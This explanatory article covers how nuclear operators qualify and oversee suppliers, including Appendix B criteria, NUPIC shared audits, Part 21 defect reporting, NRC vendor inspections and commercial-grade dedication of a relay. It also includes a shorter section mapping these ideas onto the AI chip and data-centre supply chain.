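# Qualifying and overseeing suppliers of AI hardware and safety-relevant components

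## What does it mean to qualify and oversee a supplier?

Qualifying a supplier means deciding, based on evidence, that a company can deliver a stated kind of product or service to the required standard. Overseeing a supplier means continuing to check it for as long as it keeps delivering. Nuclear plant owners and airlines depend on both, because they buy most of their equipment from other companies and a faulty part can contribute to an accident. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) also depend on outsiders for chips, servers and data centres, and sometimes for testing their models.

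The operator is the company that uses the equipment and is responsible for its safety. A supplier is an outside company that designs, makes, installs, tests or maintains equipment for the operator, or provides the operator with a service. Most suppliers have their own suppliers, called sub-tier suppliers, and the operator usually has no contract with them. The basic difficulty is that the operator is responsible for a part even though the supplier is the one who knows how it was made.

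The law leaves that burden with the operator. *Appendix B to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations, the American quality rule for nuclear plants, last amended in March 2026, lets an operator delegate quality assurance work to contractors but holds the operator responsible for it. In Britain, a nuclear licensee is liable for injury or damage from a nuclear occurrence even without proof of fault, according to *Supply chain management arrangements for the procurement of nuclear safety related items* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

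Inspecting a finished part can't reveal everything. A weld can look sound even though the welder followed the wrong procedure. The American rule therefore treats welding and heat treating as special processes, which only qualified people may carry out, using qualified procedures. Where inspecting the product is impossible or impractical, someone has to monitor the methods, equipment and people that produce it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives its inspectors similar guidance about critical characteristics, which are the properties a buyer must verify to have reasonable assurance that an item will perform its safety function. If tests after delivery can't verify one of these effectively, the buyer should arrange to verify it during manufacture.

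Finding a fault late is also expensive. EPRI's *Advanced Nuclear Technology* (2013), a guide from the American electricity industry's research institute, describes a large piece of equipment that takes a year or more to make and then fails its final inspection. The project has to pay for the rework and wait for it to be finished.

An operator that can't see everything still needs staff who know what to ask for. British regulators call an operator an "intelligent customer" if it can specify the work, supervise it and judge the result technically. Senior regulators from nine countries treat this ability as essential in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Nuclear Regulator's Role in Assessing Licensee Oversight* (2011). They also warn that an operator that cedes control of its core activities to a contractor no longer holds primary responsibility in any real sense.

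### A good company and a good design

Product qualification is proof that a design performs its function under the conditions it must withstand. In nuclear power, these conditions include accidents, and ONR expects the proof to hold for the equipment's whole working life. If an American operator relies on a test to verify a design feature, it must test a prototype under the most adverse conditions the design allows for. A successful test does not show whether the factory will make every later unit to the same design.

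A product can be qualified even when the company that makes it should not be. For example, a relay, which is an electrically operated switch, might have to start a cooling pump after an earthquake. Engineers heat a prototype and shake it, and it switches correctly every time, so the design passes. The factory then changes to a cheaper plastic for the housing without telling anyone. The relays it ships look like the prototype but may crack in the heat.

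The reverse can also happen. Another company trains its staff well, calibrates its instruments and builds each relay exactly to the drawing, but nobody has tested whether that design withstands shaking. In an earthquake, the relay's contacts bounce open and the pump doesn't start. The company might deserve its approval as a manufacturer, but every relay it builds to that design has the same fault.

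Most of the evidence about a company concerns its quality assurance programme, the documented system by which it controls design, purchasing, manufacture, testing and the correction of errors. The Code of Federal Regulations defines quality assurance as all the planned actions that give adequate confidence in an item, and quality control as the part of quality assurance that deals with the item's physical characteristics. For example, measuring a relay is quality control, but quality assurance also includes making sure that the person measuring it has a calibrated gauge and did not build the relay.

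### The life of a purchase

A purchase starts with a specification, and mistakes in it affect later stages. ONR observes that a poor specification makes it hard for even a capable supplier to deliver the right item first time. The specification should name the design codes, the tests and the records that must come with the item, and the supplier should learn at this stage whether safety depends mainly on the item. The specification also matters legally, because *§ 21.3 Definitions* in the Code of Federal Regulations defines a deviation as a departure from the technical requirements in a procurement document. If the buyer forgets to require earthquake resistance in the contract, a relay without it is not a deviation.

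Next, the operator evaluates the company before signing a contract. ONR's inspectors look for evidence that the operator has examined the supplier's technical ability, its capacity to make the required quantity, and its organisational culture. The operator should also confirm that the supplier oversees its own suppliers. A good reputation can be out of date. EPRI's warning signs include a long gap since the company last made the item, a significant change in its production, and an order much larger than any it has filled before. If the evaluation goes well, the operator can add the company to its approved-supplier list, which records the companies it may buy from and the items it may buy from each.

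The purchaser then has to use contracts to pass its requirements down the supply chain. EPRI describes a purchaser at each tier turning its customer's requirements into requirements for its own suppliers. A requirement can be lost or weakened at each step, and the operator is not a party to most of them. American rules address this by having purchase documents require contractors and subcontractors, to the extent necessary, to run their own quality assurance programmes. ONR also wants every contract to give the purchaser a right of access, so that it can visit a factory several tiers down.

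During manufacture, the main tool is the quality plan, which lists every step in making the item. The supplier writes it and the purchaser agrees to it in advance. The purchaser can insert a hold point, beyond which work may not proceed without its consent. For the relay, a sensible hold point would be just before the factory seals the housing. A supplier that is unsure of a requirement before starting work raises a technical query. If it has already made something outside the limits, it reports a non-conformance, and the purchaser or its design engineers decide whether to accept the item as it is or have the supplier rework it. ONR adds that operators should consider the cumulative effect of these decisions, since several small concessions on one item may matter together.

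EFCOG's *NQA-1 Sub-Part 2.14 Crosswalk*, a guidance document from a group of US Department of Energy contractors, lists the ways the American nuclear quality standard NQA-1 allows a buyer to accept an item: a certificate from the supplier, verification at the factory, an inspection on receipt, a test after installation, or a combination of these. Receiving inspection covers features such as identification, physical characteristics and freedom from damage, so it would catch the wrong relay or a broken one but might well miss a switch to cheaper plastic.

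Purchasing continues after installation because operators have to repair or replace equipment as it wears out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports that in some countries more than 20% of nuclear plant equipment is obsolete. Some original makers have gone out of business, and others have stopped offering their products with nuclear certification, usually because demand has fallen. The operator may then have to qualify a new company to make an old part from incomplete drawings.

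When a fault is found in a delivered part, someone must work out how serious it is. Under the American definitions, a deviation in a delivered part counts as a defect if an evaluation finds that it could create a "substantial safety hazard", meaning a loss of safety function that greatly reduces the protection of the public. Reporting faults matters because the same fault can appear in many parts. The IAEA points out that if a plant loses confidence in one relay module or type of cable, it may have to replace a large number of components in many places.

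ONR expects operators to increase their checks on a supplier that performs badly and, if necessary, to withdraw the contract. A supplier that consistently delivers correctly may get lighter checks, such as an inspection on receipt instead of at its factory. Removing a company from the approved list protects only future purchases. Relays it has already sold stay in the plant until somebody finds and replaces them. Removal is also a weak threat if no other company makes the part.

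### Who decides, and who answers for a mistake

In nuclear power, the operator usually qualifies its own suppliers. If it approves a company that makes bad parts, it answers to the regulator for that decision, and the supplier answers to the operator under the contract. The regulator checks how well the operator oversees its suppliers. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency describes these checks as sampling and says they should not duplicate the operator's oversight. This arrangement keeps responsibility with the operator, but it relies on the operator having the skill and bargaining power to examine its suppliers properly.

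The state can instead license the supplier, as aviation authorities do with aircraft manufacturers and repair stations. The licensed company then answers directly to the state for the quality of its work, and the authority must defend its judgement if it licensed an unfit company. Nuclear law does this to a limited extent. A company that applies for a licence to manufacture reactors must describe its quality assurance programme to the regulator, and that company has the duty to retain responsibility under the Code of Federal Regulations. Licensing the supplier does not free the operator of responsibility. An airline, for example, still has to keep its aircraft airworthy.

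An independent body can also certify the supplier, typically by auditing its management system against a published standard such as ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks the certifiers. A careless certifier may lose its accreditation or face a claim from its client, but the operator remains responsible for the part. ONR expects suppliers to hold accredited certificates, but says these should not stop a purchaser from evaluating any level of the supply chain directly. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, is stricter and, as EPRI notes, does not consider an ISO 9000 programme equivalent to a nuclear one.

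Real systems mix these arrangements. British health and safety law places duties on anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work, whether or not they hold a licence. They must make the article safe so far as is reasonably practicable, test it as necessary, and give the user adequate information. ONR enforces these duties for articles intended mainly for nuclear sites. The state can therefore hold a British valve maker responsible for its own failings, while the plant owner remains responsible for choosing that supplier.

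### The graded approach

The graded approach means matching the strictness of these checks to the consequences of failure. American nuclear operators must control the quality of each item to an extent consistent with its importance to safety, and must reassess their contractors at intervals that reflect the importance, complexity and quantity of what they supply. The approach is also practical, according to the IAEA, because a nuclear facility buys so many items that it has to plan where to focus its attention.

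An item's grade depends more on how it is used than on the item itself. The relay that starts the cooling pump needs a tested design and a factory visit, while an identical relay that switches the canteen lights needs neither. Once the operator has determined the consequences of failure, it can raise or lower the level of checking based on factors such as the supplier's record, how new the product is and how hard it will be to inspect later.

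Grading's weakness is its dependence on the first classification. If an operator grades a part too low, the part gets little scrutiny and the mistake may stay hidden until it fails. Classifications can also become outdated. For example, two safety systems may count as independent because different companies supply them, and then one company buys the other. ONR tells its inspectors to ask whether the operator has reviewed such cases after a merger. It also suggests that operators map their supply chains to direct their checks to the tiers where the risk is highest.

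### Who supplies whom in AI

The AI industry has a similarly long supply chain. It centres on the AI accelerator, a chip built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. The table is simplified. Some companies fill several of these roles, and some laboratories own their data centres.

| Company | What it supplies, and to whom | How it could affect safety |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Designs accelerators and their built-in software, for server makers and data-centre companies | A flaw could let an intruder steal a model or falsify a chip's record of what it is running |
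| Foundry | Manufactures the silicon for the chip designer | An altered circuit would be very hard to find in a finished chip |
| Packaging firm | Joins the silicon to memory and a base, for the designer or the foundry | It could substitute or damage a component after the foundry's own tests |
| Server maker | Builds accelerators into servers, for data-centre companies | Its management software could give an outsider control of the machine |
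| Data-centre company | Houses and runs the servers, for AI laboratories | It controls physical access, power and cooling |
| AI laboratory | Trains models and offers them to the public and to businesses | It decides which safeguards to use and when to release a model |
| Outside evaluator | Tests models, for laboratories or governments | It could miss a dangerous ability and give false reassurance |

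The AI laboratory is the obvious operator of the model. The data-centre company is both the operator of its own buildings and machines and a supplier to the laboratory. Several contracts separate the foundry from the laboratory, so the laboratory may have no right to visit the foundry or see its records. In *Supply chain*, a policy brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, Brackett (2026) notes that chip manufacturing depends on a handful of companies, above all Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. An AI laboratory that removed that company from its approved-supplier list would have few ways to replace it.

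Any of these companies could hold a safety-relevant role, meaning that its failure, or sabotage of its product, could cause serious harm or disable a safeguard. It is harder to tell which of them do. American nuclear law classifies parts by function. A part of a power plant is a "basic component" if it affects the plant's ability to keep the reactor's coolant boundary intact, shut the reactor down safely, or prevent or limit serious accidents. The Code of Federal Regulations extends the term to safety-related services connected with such parts, including analysis, testing and consulting, whoever performs them. By that logic, both a chip and an outside evaluator's work would count if the model's safety depended on them.

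There is no agreed list of this kind for AI equipment. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "safety component" mainly for AI systems that perform safety functions in other products and in infrastructure. It does not classify the chips and servers that run a model by their importance to safety. A data-centre company can reasonably argue that an accelerator is ordinary commercial equipment, since a broken one usually only interrupts a calculation. That argument is weaker if a laboratory relies on the same chip to protect a model from theft or to supply attestation, a signed statement by the device about its identity and the software it is running.

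Brackett warns that a broad definition of the AI supply chain spreads attention too thin, while a narrow one leaves out important risks. She also finds no meaningful consensus on how to evaluate whether AI infrastructure is trustworthy. A safety label brings the added expense of audits and paperwork, and a company may prefer to leave a small market, as some nuclear suppliers did when they gave up their certification. Without a common list, each laboratory and data-centre company has to decide for itself which parts need the strictest checks, and two of them can grade the same chip differently.

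## How does a nuclear operator qualify a supplier, and what does the regulator check?

American nuclear power is the fullest example of a system in which operators approve their own suppliers. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Vendor Inspection Program* (2010), an operator that needs a relay for a safety system can either order it from a company whose nuclear quality assurance programme it has audited and approved, or buy an ordinary commercial relay and check it through commercial-grade dedication. Operators audit suppliers against Appendix B, the American quality rule for nuclear plants, and usually against an industry standard that spells out the rule.

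### The 18 criteria of Appendix B

The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated American nuclear plants before the NRC, issued Appendix B in 1970. The rule's 18 criteria fall roughly into seven groups.

| Subject | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | I Organisation; II Quality assurance programme |
| Design | III Design control |
| Purchasing | IV Procurement documents; VII Purchased material, equipment and services |
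| Paperwork | V Instructions, procedures and drawings; VI Document control; XVII Records |
| Manufacture and testing | IX Special processes; X Inspection; XI Test control; XII Measuring and test equipment |
| Tracking and storage | VIII Identification of parts; XIII Handling, storage and shipping; XIV Inspection, test and operating status |
| Finding and correcting mistakes | XV Nonconforming parts; XVI Corrective action; XVIII Audits |

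Criterion IV requires the operator's purchase orders to include or refer to every regulatory and design requirement that the part needs for adequate quality. The same rule covers orders placed by the operator's contractors and subcontractors. If the relay's housing must withstand an earthquake, the relay maker's order for housings must therefore include the earthquake requirement too.

Under Criterion VII in the Code of Federal Regulations, the operator must evaluate the supplier, inspect its work, and hold documents showing that each part conforms to what was ordered. The documents must be at the plant before anyone installs or uses the part, and they must stay there. They must also identify the codes, standards or specifications that the part meets, so a certificate that merely calls a relay "nuclear grade" is not enough.

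Under Criterion XVI, a company must promptly find and correct anything that harms quality. If the problem is significant, it must also find the cause, act to prevent a repeat, and report all this to the appropriate managers. Suppose a relay maker finds a cracked housing that could stop the relay from switching, and the housing cracked because the plastic had changed. The company must replace the housing, trace the crack to the new plastic, and find out why nobody in purchasing noticed the change.

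Criterion XVIII requires planned, periodic audits of the whole quality programme. The auditors must be trained, follow written procedures or checklists, and have no direct responsibility for the area they are auditing. Where they find serious weaknesses, they audit again. Criterion I requires quality staff to report to a level of management that makes them sufficiently independent of cost and schedule when either conflicts with safety.

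### How the rule reaches a supplier

Most suppliers do not hold an NRC licence, and Appendix B does not directly require them to run a quality programme. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, they have this duty only if a contract imposes it, so when a company omits the requirement from its orders, the suppliers further down the chain are not bound by it.

What the NRC can do when it finds a problem depends on whether the requirement binds the supplier by law or only by contract. *Vendor Inspections* (2023), a chapter of the NRC's inspection manual, calls a breach of a legally binding requirement a violation. It calls a supplier's failure to meet a contractual requirement that the NRC has not imposed on it directly, such as Appendix B, a nonconformance. In either case, the NRC normally asks the supplier to explain the cause, describe its corrections and say when it will finish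 them.

Appendix B is too general to serve as an audit checklist. NQA-1, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), has a more detailed requirement for each of the 18 criteria. For example, Appendix B requires "appropriately trained" auditors, while NQA-1 specifies the experience and examination a person needs before leading an audit. The NRC reviews new editions of NQA-1 and lists those it accepts in Regulatory Guide 1.28. Revision 6 endorses the 2017, 2019 and 2022 editions, according to the December 2024 issue of *The Vendor Times*, the NRC's newsletter for suppliers.

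NEI (2025), the American nuclear industry's trade association, says that NQA-1 and its predecessors are the only quality standards the NRC has endorsed for meeting Appendix B. It also says that plant closures and the cost of NQA-1 programmes have reduced the number of nuclear suppliers. NEI has asked the NRC to let operators make more use of companies that follow ISO 9001, and NRC staff were still reviewing the request in December 2025.

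### From application to approved list

Suppose a relay maker wants to sell to a nuclear plant for the first time. It sends the operator its quality assurance manual, and the operator's auditors compare it with Appendix B and NQA-1. They might find that the company has no procedure for reporting defects. It would make sense for the company to write one before anyone visits the factory.

At the factory, the auditors check whether people follow the manual. One good method is to choose a finished relay and trace it backwards. Its serial number should lead to a test record, the record should name the instrument used, and the instrument should have been in calibration that day. The auditors can also compare the approved housing material with the invoice for the plastic, which would probably show if the factory had already switched to a cheaper one.

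The auditors then give the company their findings. If a gauge was out of calibration, the company has to recalibrate it, check the relays it was used to measure, and explain why nobody recalled the gauge for calibration. Once the operator accepts the answers, it can add the company to its approved-supplier list, with a note of what the audit covered. Approval to make relays at one factory should not extend to a second factory that the auditors never visited, or to design work they never examined.

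A supplier's reputation does not exempt it from assessment. In June 2024 the NRC told operators that they must assess the US Department of Energy's national laboratories before using them for safety-related work. Operators may skip the assessment for federal agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose programmes the NRC already considers acceptable. The national laboratories do not qualify for this exception because contractors run them.

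The first audit also has to include a visit to the supplier. During the COVID-19 pandemic the NRC approved fully remote audits and let operators exceed the usual interval between audits by 25%. These allowances ended with the public health emergency in May 2023, although an operator that has them in its approved programme may use them again in a new emergency. In August 2025 the NRC warned in Information Notice 2025-04 that operators might misuse the allowances by qualifying a new supplier through a fully remote audit or by wrongly deciding that an emergency exists. The caution about new suppliers is sensible because the supplier largely controls what the camera shows in a remote audit, and the operator has no earlier visit to compare it with.

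Appendix B sets no fixed interval for repeating an audit. American operators customarily audit an active supplier every three years and evaluate its record every year in between, so the pandemic extension allowed a delay of up to nine months. The annual evaluation is mostly desk work. Staff review the results of receiving inspections, the supplier's nonconformance notices, its products' performance in service, and any audits by other customers. If the record is poor, they can bring the next audit forward. A factory could still change the plastic in its relays a month after an audit and ship them for almost three years before the next one. Staff would learn of the change from the annual evaluation only if a delivery test, a failure or a customer's complaint had already exposed it.

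### Sharing audits through NUPIC

American and foreign nuclear utilities share audits through the Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation (NUPIC), because a supplier with many utility customers could otherwise spend much of its year hosting similar audits. At the time of the 2010 audit, NUPIC evaluated suppliers that had at least five of its members as customers. A joint team follows a common checklist based on Appendix B, NQA-1 and the federal rules for reporting defects. According to the NRC's *Vendor Inspection Program Plan* (2022), NUPIC also carries out limited audits outside the normal schedule when a supplier has a specific weakness.

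Appendix B permits an operator to rely on a joint audit, but the operator remains responsible and has to decide whether the audit covered what it wants to buy. An audit of a company's motor factory is poor evidence about its relays. The operator also has to write its own technical requirements, because NUPIC's auditors don't know how it will use the part, such as which pump a relay will start. It must also decide whether an open finding affects its order, and accept each delivery.

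Sharing audits also has a drawback: if the audit team misses a weakness, every customer relying on that audit misses it too, whereas with separate audits another utility's team might find it the next year. The threshold of five customers also left individual utilities to audit smaller suppliers themselves. To illustrate how it chooses companies to inspect, the NRC uses a hypothetical maker of welding materials that neither it nor NUPIC has ever examined. Individual utilities or other customers may have audited the company, but the NRC would not necessarily know.

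### The duty to report a defect

A supplier that discovers its own mistake has a reason to keep quiet about it. Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 therefore requires the directors and responsible officers of companies that build, own, operate or supply components for nuclear facilities to report defects and noncompliance. Part 21 of the NRC's regulations, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (eCFR), sets out the detailed rules. Because the duty comes from a statute, it binds the supplier directly, whatever its contract says. A director or officer who knowingly fails to report can face a civil penalty.

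Part 21 applies to basic components, the parts and associated services on which a plant's main safety functions depend. It also covers commercial parts that an organisation has accepted for a safety function, a process called dedication. The organisation that dedicates a part must evaluate deviations, report defects and keep auditable records, according to the eCFR. It may be the manufacturer, a third party or the operator itself.

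A company that discovers a deviation from the purchase documents has 60 days from discovery to evaluate whether the deviation could create a substantial safety hazard, and must send the NRC an interim report if it needs longer. A relay maker often can't judge this because it doesn't know how its customers use the relay. It must then inform them within five working days of determining that it can't do the evaluation, so that they can do it. The NRC introduced a time limit for this step in 1991, according to its *Information Notice No. 91-76* (1991).

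If the evaluation finds a defect, staff have five working days to tell a director or responsible officer. The eCFR then allows two days for an initial notice to the NRC by fax or telephone, and a written report is due within 30 days. The company does not have to report if that director or officer actually knows that the NRC already has written notice of the defect. Even if everyone meets these deadlines, the NRC might first hear of a serious defect more than two months after its discovery.

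Companies must also mention Part 21 in their purchase documents for basic components, so that their suppliers know the duty applies to them. In May 2024, NRC inspectors visited Doosan Enerbility in South Korea, which was making forgings for replacement steam generators for the Surry plant in Virginia. The NRC reported a potential violation because Doosan had not invoked Part 21 in its purchase documents for safety-related components and services. Doosan's suppliers might not have known that they were supplying a nuclear plant, or that they had to report anything.

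### What the NRC inspects

The NRC first reviews a document in which each operator describes its quality assurance programme. The operator needs NRC approval before making any change that reduces its commitments, such as auditing suppliers less often. It can make other changes first and submit them afterwards. In 2025 the NRC checked eight sets of these other changes to see whether they left the commitments intact, and reviewed three submissions under the procedure for reductions.

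The NRC also inspects suppliers, mainly to see whether operators are overseeing them properly. A typical inspection involves four people and 560 hours of work, including preparation and the report. The supplier usually gets 30 days' notice, but inspectors can arrive unannounced. If they are following up an allegation, they must not reveal this to the supplier. They check a sample of the supplier's work against its procedures, its contracts and Part 21.

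The NRC expects managers to use their judgement to choose about three-quarters of the suppliers it inspects, considering matters such as allegations, counterfeiting risks and major plant modifications. Specialist staff recommend the rest after considering each supplier's record and how important its product is to safety.

In fiscal year 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025, NRC staff completed 17 supplier-related activities: 13 vendor inspections, 3 licensing audits and 1 observation of a NUPIC audit. They issued 8 nonconformances, for failures in design control, procurement documents, testing, measuring equipment, the handling of nonconforming parts, and corrective action. The previous year, staff completed 21 activities, including 17 vendor inspections, and issued 18 nonconformances. They also found 3 violations of Part 21.

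The inspectors visited different companies for different reasons in the two years, so the results do not show that suppliers improved. The NRC says that the 2025 findings do not indicate an industry trend. Most of the visits in the NRC's *2025 Inspection Reports* had a "limited scope" and covered selected portions of a company's programme. The companies included a pump manufacturer, testing laboratories, an engineering firm and a supplier of software for analysing electrical systems. A clean report on one of these companies applies only to the portions that the inspectors examined.

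Thirteen inspections a year can also cover only a small share of the operators and other organisations that fall under Part 21. There are about 2,000 of them, according to the NRC's *3150-0035 Reporting of Defects + Noncompliance Revised Supporting Statement*. At that rate, the NRC would need roughly 150 years to visit each of them once. The comparison is rough, since the 2,000 include the operators.

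A sample of 13 suppliers could miss serious problems even if they were fairly common. Suppose the NRC chose the 13 at random and its inspectors always recognised a serious problem. If one supplier in 20 had such a problem, the chance of finding none would be 0.95^13, or about 51%. If one in five did, the chance would still be about 5%. The NRC does not choose suppliers at random, so its findings can't give a reliable estimate of how common problems are. If it concentrates on companies it is already concerned about, the findings will probably make the industry look worse than it is.

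The inspections are better at finding particular faults. In one visit, inspectors can establish that a laboratory used uncalibrated instruments, and the NRC can then warn the plants that relied on the results. A visit can also test the operators' oversight, because a basic failure at a company that NUPIC recently passed gives inspectors good reason to question the NUPIC audit. However, the NRC can learn very little about NUPIC's other audits by observing a single one in a year.

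### The 2010 audit and what changed

The NRC's Office of the Inspector General raised similar doubts in 2010. Its auditors watched eight supplier inspections and one NUPIC audit and conducted 46 interviews. They found that the branch responsible for routine inspections did not know how many suppliers it had to oversee. Staff estimates ranged from 300 to "thousands", because suppliers do not have to register with the NRC. The branch was inspecting 13 to 17 companies a year, and the office thought these were unlikely to represent the rest.

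The branch chose which companies to inspect largely through discussion among staff. Another NRC office had adapted a risk-based selection method from the Federal Aviation Administration in 2004, but most of the inspection staff did not seem to know about it. On one visit the auditors watched, the inspectors arrived without knowing how the company was organised, what work it did or how it was connected to the operator.

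Many suppliers were confused about their duties. Of the 57 inspection reports the NRC issued between January 2006 and March 2010, 32 cited at least one violation of Part 21. One quality manager said a customer had criticised his company for reporting a deviation it should not have reported, and then for not reporting one it should have. The NRC had published no guidance describing an acceptable way to comply. Some companies also admitted that they did not always pass NRC information on to their own suppliers.

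The sample was not random, so the figure of 32 in 57 cannot be applied to all suppliers. A violation could also involve an inadequate procedure even if every part was sound, so the figure does not show how many suppliers were hiding dangerous defects. The confusion was still serious, because a company that misunderstands Part 21 may fail to report a dangerous defect.

The NRC caused some of the confusion. It allowed suppliers to rely on accredited calibration laboratories without auditing them if they took certain extra steps, but the steps varied between NRC documents. During one inspection, the auditors saw the NRC cite a supplier for approving an accredited laboratory without an audit, even though NRC guidance may not have required one.

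The auditors made ten recommendations, including one on counterfeit parts, and the NRC's current programme addresses several of them. The programme now has a written purpose, performance measures, a documented way of selecting companies, and a database of suppliers drawn partly from operators' approved-supplier lists. The NRC also publishes a newsletter and a page of common questions, and its website groups past findings by the criterion that the supplier failed to meet. Guidance on complying with Part 21 did not appear until 2018. Suppliers still do not have to register, so the database depends on what the NRC learns from operators, industry groups and defect reports.

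The number of inspections has not grown. The NRC carried out 13 in fiscal 2025, the bottom of the range that the auditors considered too small to be representative. The NRC says its programme met nine of its ten performance measures that year and that the tenth did not apply. These measures include the number of inspections completed, the timeliness of reports and feedback from suppliers. They help check whether the NRC did the work it planned, but they don't measure whether plants receive fewer bad parts.

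The NRC has also cut back one of its main ways of explaining the rules, a workshop for suppliers and operators. About 350 people attended in June 2024, but the NRC cancelled the workshop planned for June 2026 so that its inspection staff could work on reforms required by a 2024 law and a presidential order.

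## How can an ordinary commercial part be accepted for a safety function?

An operator can use an ordinary commercial part in a safety system if the part first passes commercial-grade dedication. This means working out what the part must do for safety, then gathering evidence that it will. A part that passes counts as equivalent to one made under an Appendix B quality programme. The purchaser takes over much of the quality work that a nuclear supplier would have done, according to the NRC's *Inspection of Commercial-Grade Dedication Programs*, a 2023 procedure for its inspectors.

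Operators came to depend on dedication in the 1980s. Few companies were building new American plants by then, and some suppliers dropped their nuclear quality programmes, as EPRI's *Guideline for the Utilization of Commercial Grade Items* (1988) describes. That guideline covered only items that had no uniquely nuclear requirements, had uses outside nuclear plants, and could be ordered from a catalogue. The NRC's current definition is much wider and covers any item that affects a safety function but was not designed and made as a basic component. EPRI's *Guideline for the Acceptance of Commercial-Grade Items in Nuclear Safety-Related Applications* (2014) replaced the 1988 version, and the NRC endorses part of it in *RG 1.164*, its own guide to dedication. Companies now use dedication for new plants as well as for spare parts.

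### From safety function to critical characteristics

EPRI makes clear that dedication begins only after engineers have completed and accepted the design. Dedication checks that the delivered part has the properties the design requires, so it can't replace product qualification.

The dedicator then identifies the safety function. For the relay that starts a cooling pump, the function is to close its contacts when the control system energises its coil, and to keep them closed during and after an earthquake. A third-party dedicator that doesn't know how the plant will use the relay has to either ask the purchaser, or state the limits within which its dedication is valid and get the purchaser to agree to them.

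The next step is a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways the part could fail and what each failure would do to the safety function. In the common type of relay, for example, an electromagnet pulls on a metal arm that opens or closes the contacts. A weak battery might not supply enough voltage to move the arm. The contacts might weld together, or bounce apart when the ground shakes. The housing might crack in the heat.

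The dedicator uses these failures to identify the critical characteristics. Most of a relay's properties, such as its colour, don't affect whether it starts the pump, so the dedicator can leave them out. The definition has become stricter since 1988, when EPRI wanted assurance that the item received was the item ordered. The NRC now wants assurance that the item will perform its safety function, and a relay with the right part number can still fail that test. Staff should always check the part number on receipt, but the NRC considers part numbers and certificates alone insufficient.

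Each characteristic needs an acceptance criterion, usually a range of values, based on conditions at the plant. The table shows example criteria for an imaginary relay powered by a 125-volt battery supply. The numbers are illustrative, but several of the tests appear in EPRI's *Relay Procurement and Acceptance Checklist and Considerations* (2015).

| What could go wrong | Critical characteristic | Criterion | Method |
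|---|---|---|---|
| The battery is weak and the relay doesn't switch | Pick-up voltage, the lowest voltage that fully operates the relay | 100 V or less | Test every relay after delivery |
| The relay stays closed after the control system switches it off | Drop-out voltage, at which the relay releases | 12 V or more | Test every relay after delivery |
| The battery charger overheats the coil | Operation at high voltage | Switches normally after four hours at 140 V | Test a sample after delivery |
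| The contacts weld together | Contact rating | Switch a 1 A load 1,000 times without sticking | Test a sample, then discard it |
| Current leaks between circuits | Insulation resistance | At least 100 megohms at 500 V | Test every relay after delivery |
| The contacts bounce open in an earthquake | Contact spring force | Within the range of the prototypes that passed the shaking test | Watch the factory measure it before sealing the housing |
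| The housing cracks in the heat | Housing material | The same plastic as in the qualified prototype | Survey the maker's control of its plastic, and analyse a sample |

The dedicator carries out these checks and records the actual results. "Pick-up voltage 87 V" is more useful than "pass" because a later reader can compare it with other batches or with a new requirement. If a relay fails a check, staff have to evaluate the discrepancy before anyone can use the relay. Hanford Vit Plant's *VCGD Course Review and Introduction*, training material from an American nuclear waste treatment plant, rules out dedication if a critical characteristic can't be verified. The plant would then have to buy the part from a nuclear supplier or change the design.

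The graded approach applies to dedication too, and EFCOG's *Procurement Engineering Task Team FAQ* requires engineers to document their reasons for the degree of verification they choose. A replacement that is identical to the old part needs less analysis because the dedicator can reuse the earlier list of critical characteristics, but the dedicator must still check the new part against that list. The NRC does not accept that two parts are identical just because they meet the same industry standard. The design, materials and manufacturing process must all be the same, which is hard for a customer to know.

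### The four acceptance methods

Special tests and inspections after delivery are the most direct method. The dedicator needs a written plan, calibrated instruments and qualified people. It can carry out some tests after installation, when the relay is connected to the real pump. However, *Procurement of Items and Services from Non-Nuclear Suppliers* (Daw, Houston and colleagues, 2024) advises against relying on post-installation tests alone, because a part that works properly in the plant may not survive an earthquake.

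A commercial-grade survey is a visit to see how the maker controls particular critical characteristics, and it is narrower than the audit of a nuclear supplier. For the relay's housing, the surveyors would read the maker's procedure for buying plastic and watch staff follow it on the same or a similar product. The purchase order should name that procedure and its revision number, so that the maker has to keep using it. A survey doesn't work if the maker has no written controls. If the relay comes through a distributor, a survey of the distributor alone isn't enough, because the distributor doesn't choose the plastic.

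As with audits, utilities share surveys through NUPIC, and each buyer must check that the survey fits its own use of the part. For calibration and testing laboratories, the NRC accepts accreditation in place of a survey. Its conditions are now more specific than the varying guidance that confused suppliers in 2010. The accreditation must cover the particular service, the accrediting body must have visited the laboratory within the past 48 months, and the laboratory may not subcontract the work.

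With source verification, the purchaser's inspector goes to the factory and watches the work or the tests. This is useful when a property is hard to check in the finished part, such as the spring force inside a sealed relay, or when only the factory has the right test equipment. The inspector must understand both the product and how to audit, and authorises shipment once the results are satisfactory. Watching one batch gives little assurance about the next, so an operator that buys relays regularly will have to keep sending an inspector.

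The remaining method is to rely on the performance record of the supplier or the item. Useful evidence includes earlier dedications, maintenance tests and failure reports from other plants. The NRC says a dedicator should combine this record with at least one of the other methods. This is sensible because the record covers relays made in the past, and the factory may since have changed the design. It also covers only the conditions those relays met, so a thousand relays could work for ten years in ordinary buildings without showing whether one would survive an earthquake. Industry-wide data are acceptable alone only if they apply directly to the critical characteristics and the intended safety use, which they rarely will for accident conditions.

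Daw and colleagues, who work mainly for US Department of Energy contractors and nuclear suppliers, argue that the industry relies on dedication more than it needs to. They say NQA-1 also lets a buyer accept safety items from commercial suppliers through ordinary purchasing controls, such as a certificate backed by another quality standard or an inspection at the factory. This could avoid some duplicated paperwork, since many engineering codes already require tests and records. The argument is harder to apply to power plants because the NRC's inspection procedure describes only the two usual routes, an Appendix B programme or dedication.

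### Keeping the evidence

Dedication records have to show later readers why the dedicator accepted the part. In 2026 the NRC found that some utilities were not keeping commercial-grade survey reports for the life of the plant. NUPIC wrote to the NRC in June to question these findings, citing a table in a 1985 regulatory guide that lets operators dispose of some audit and surveillance reports after three years.

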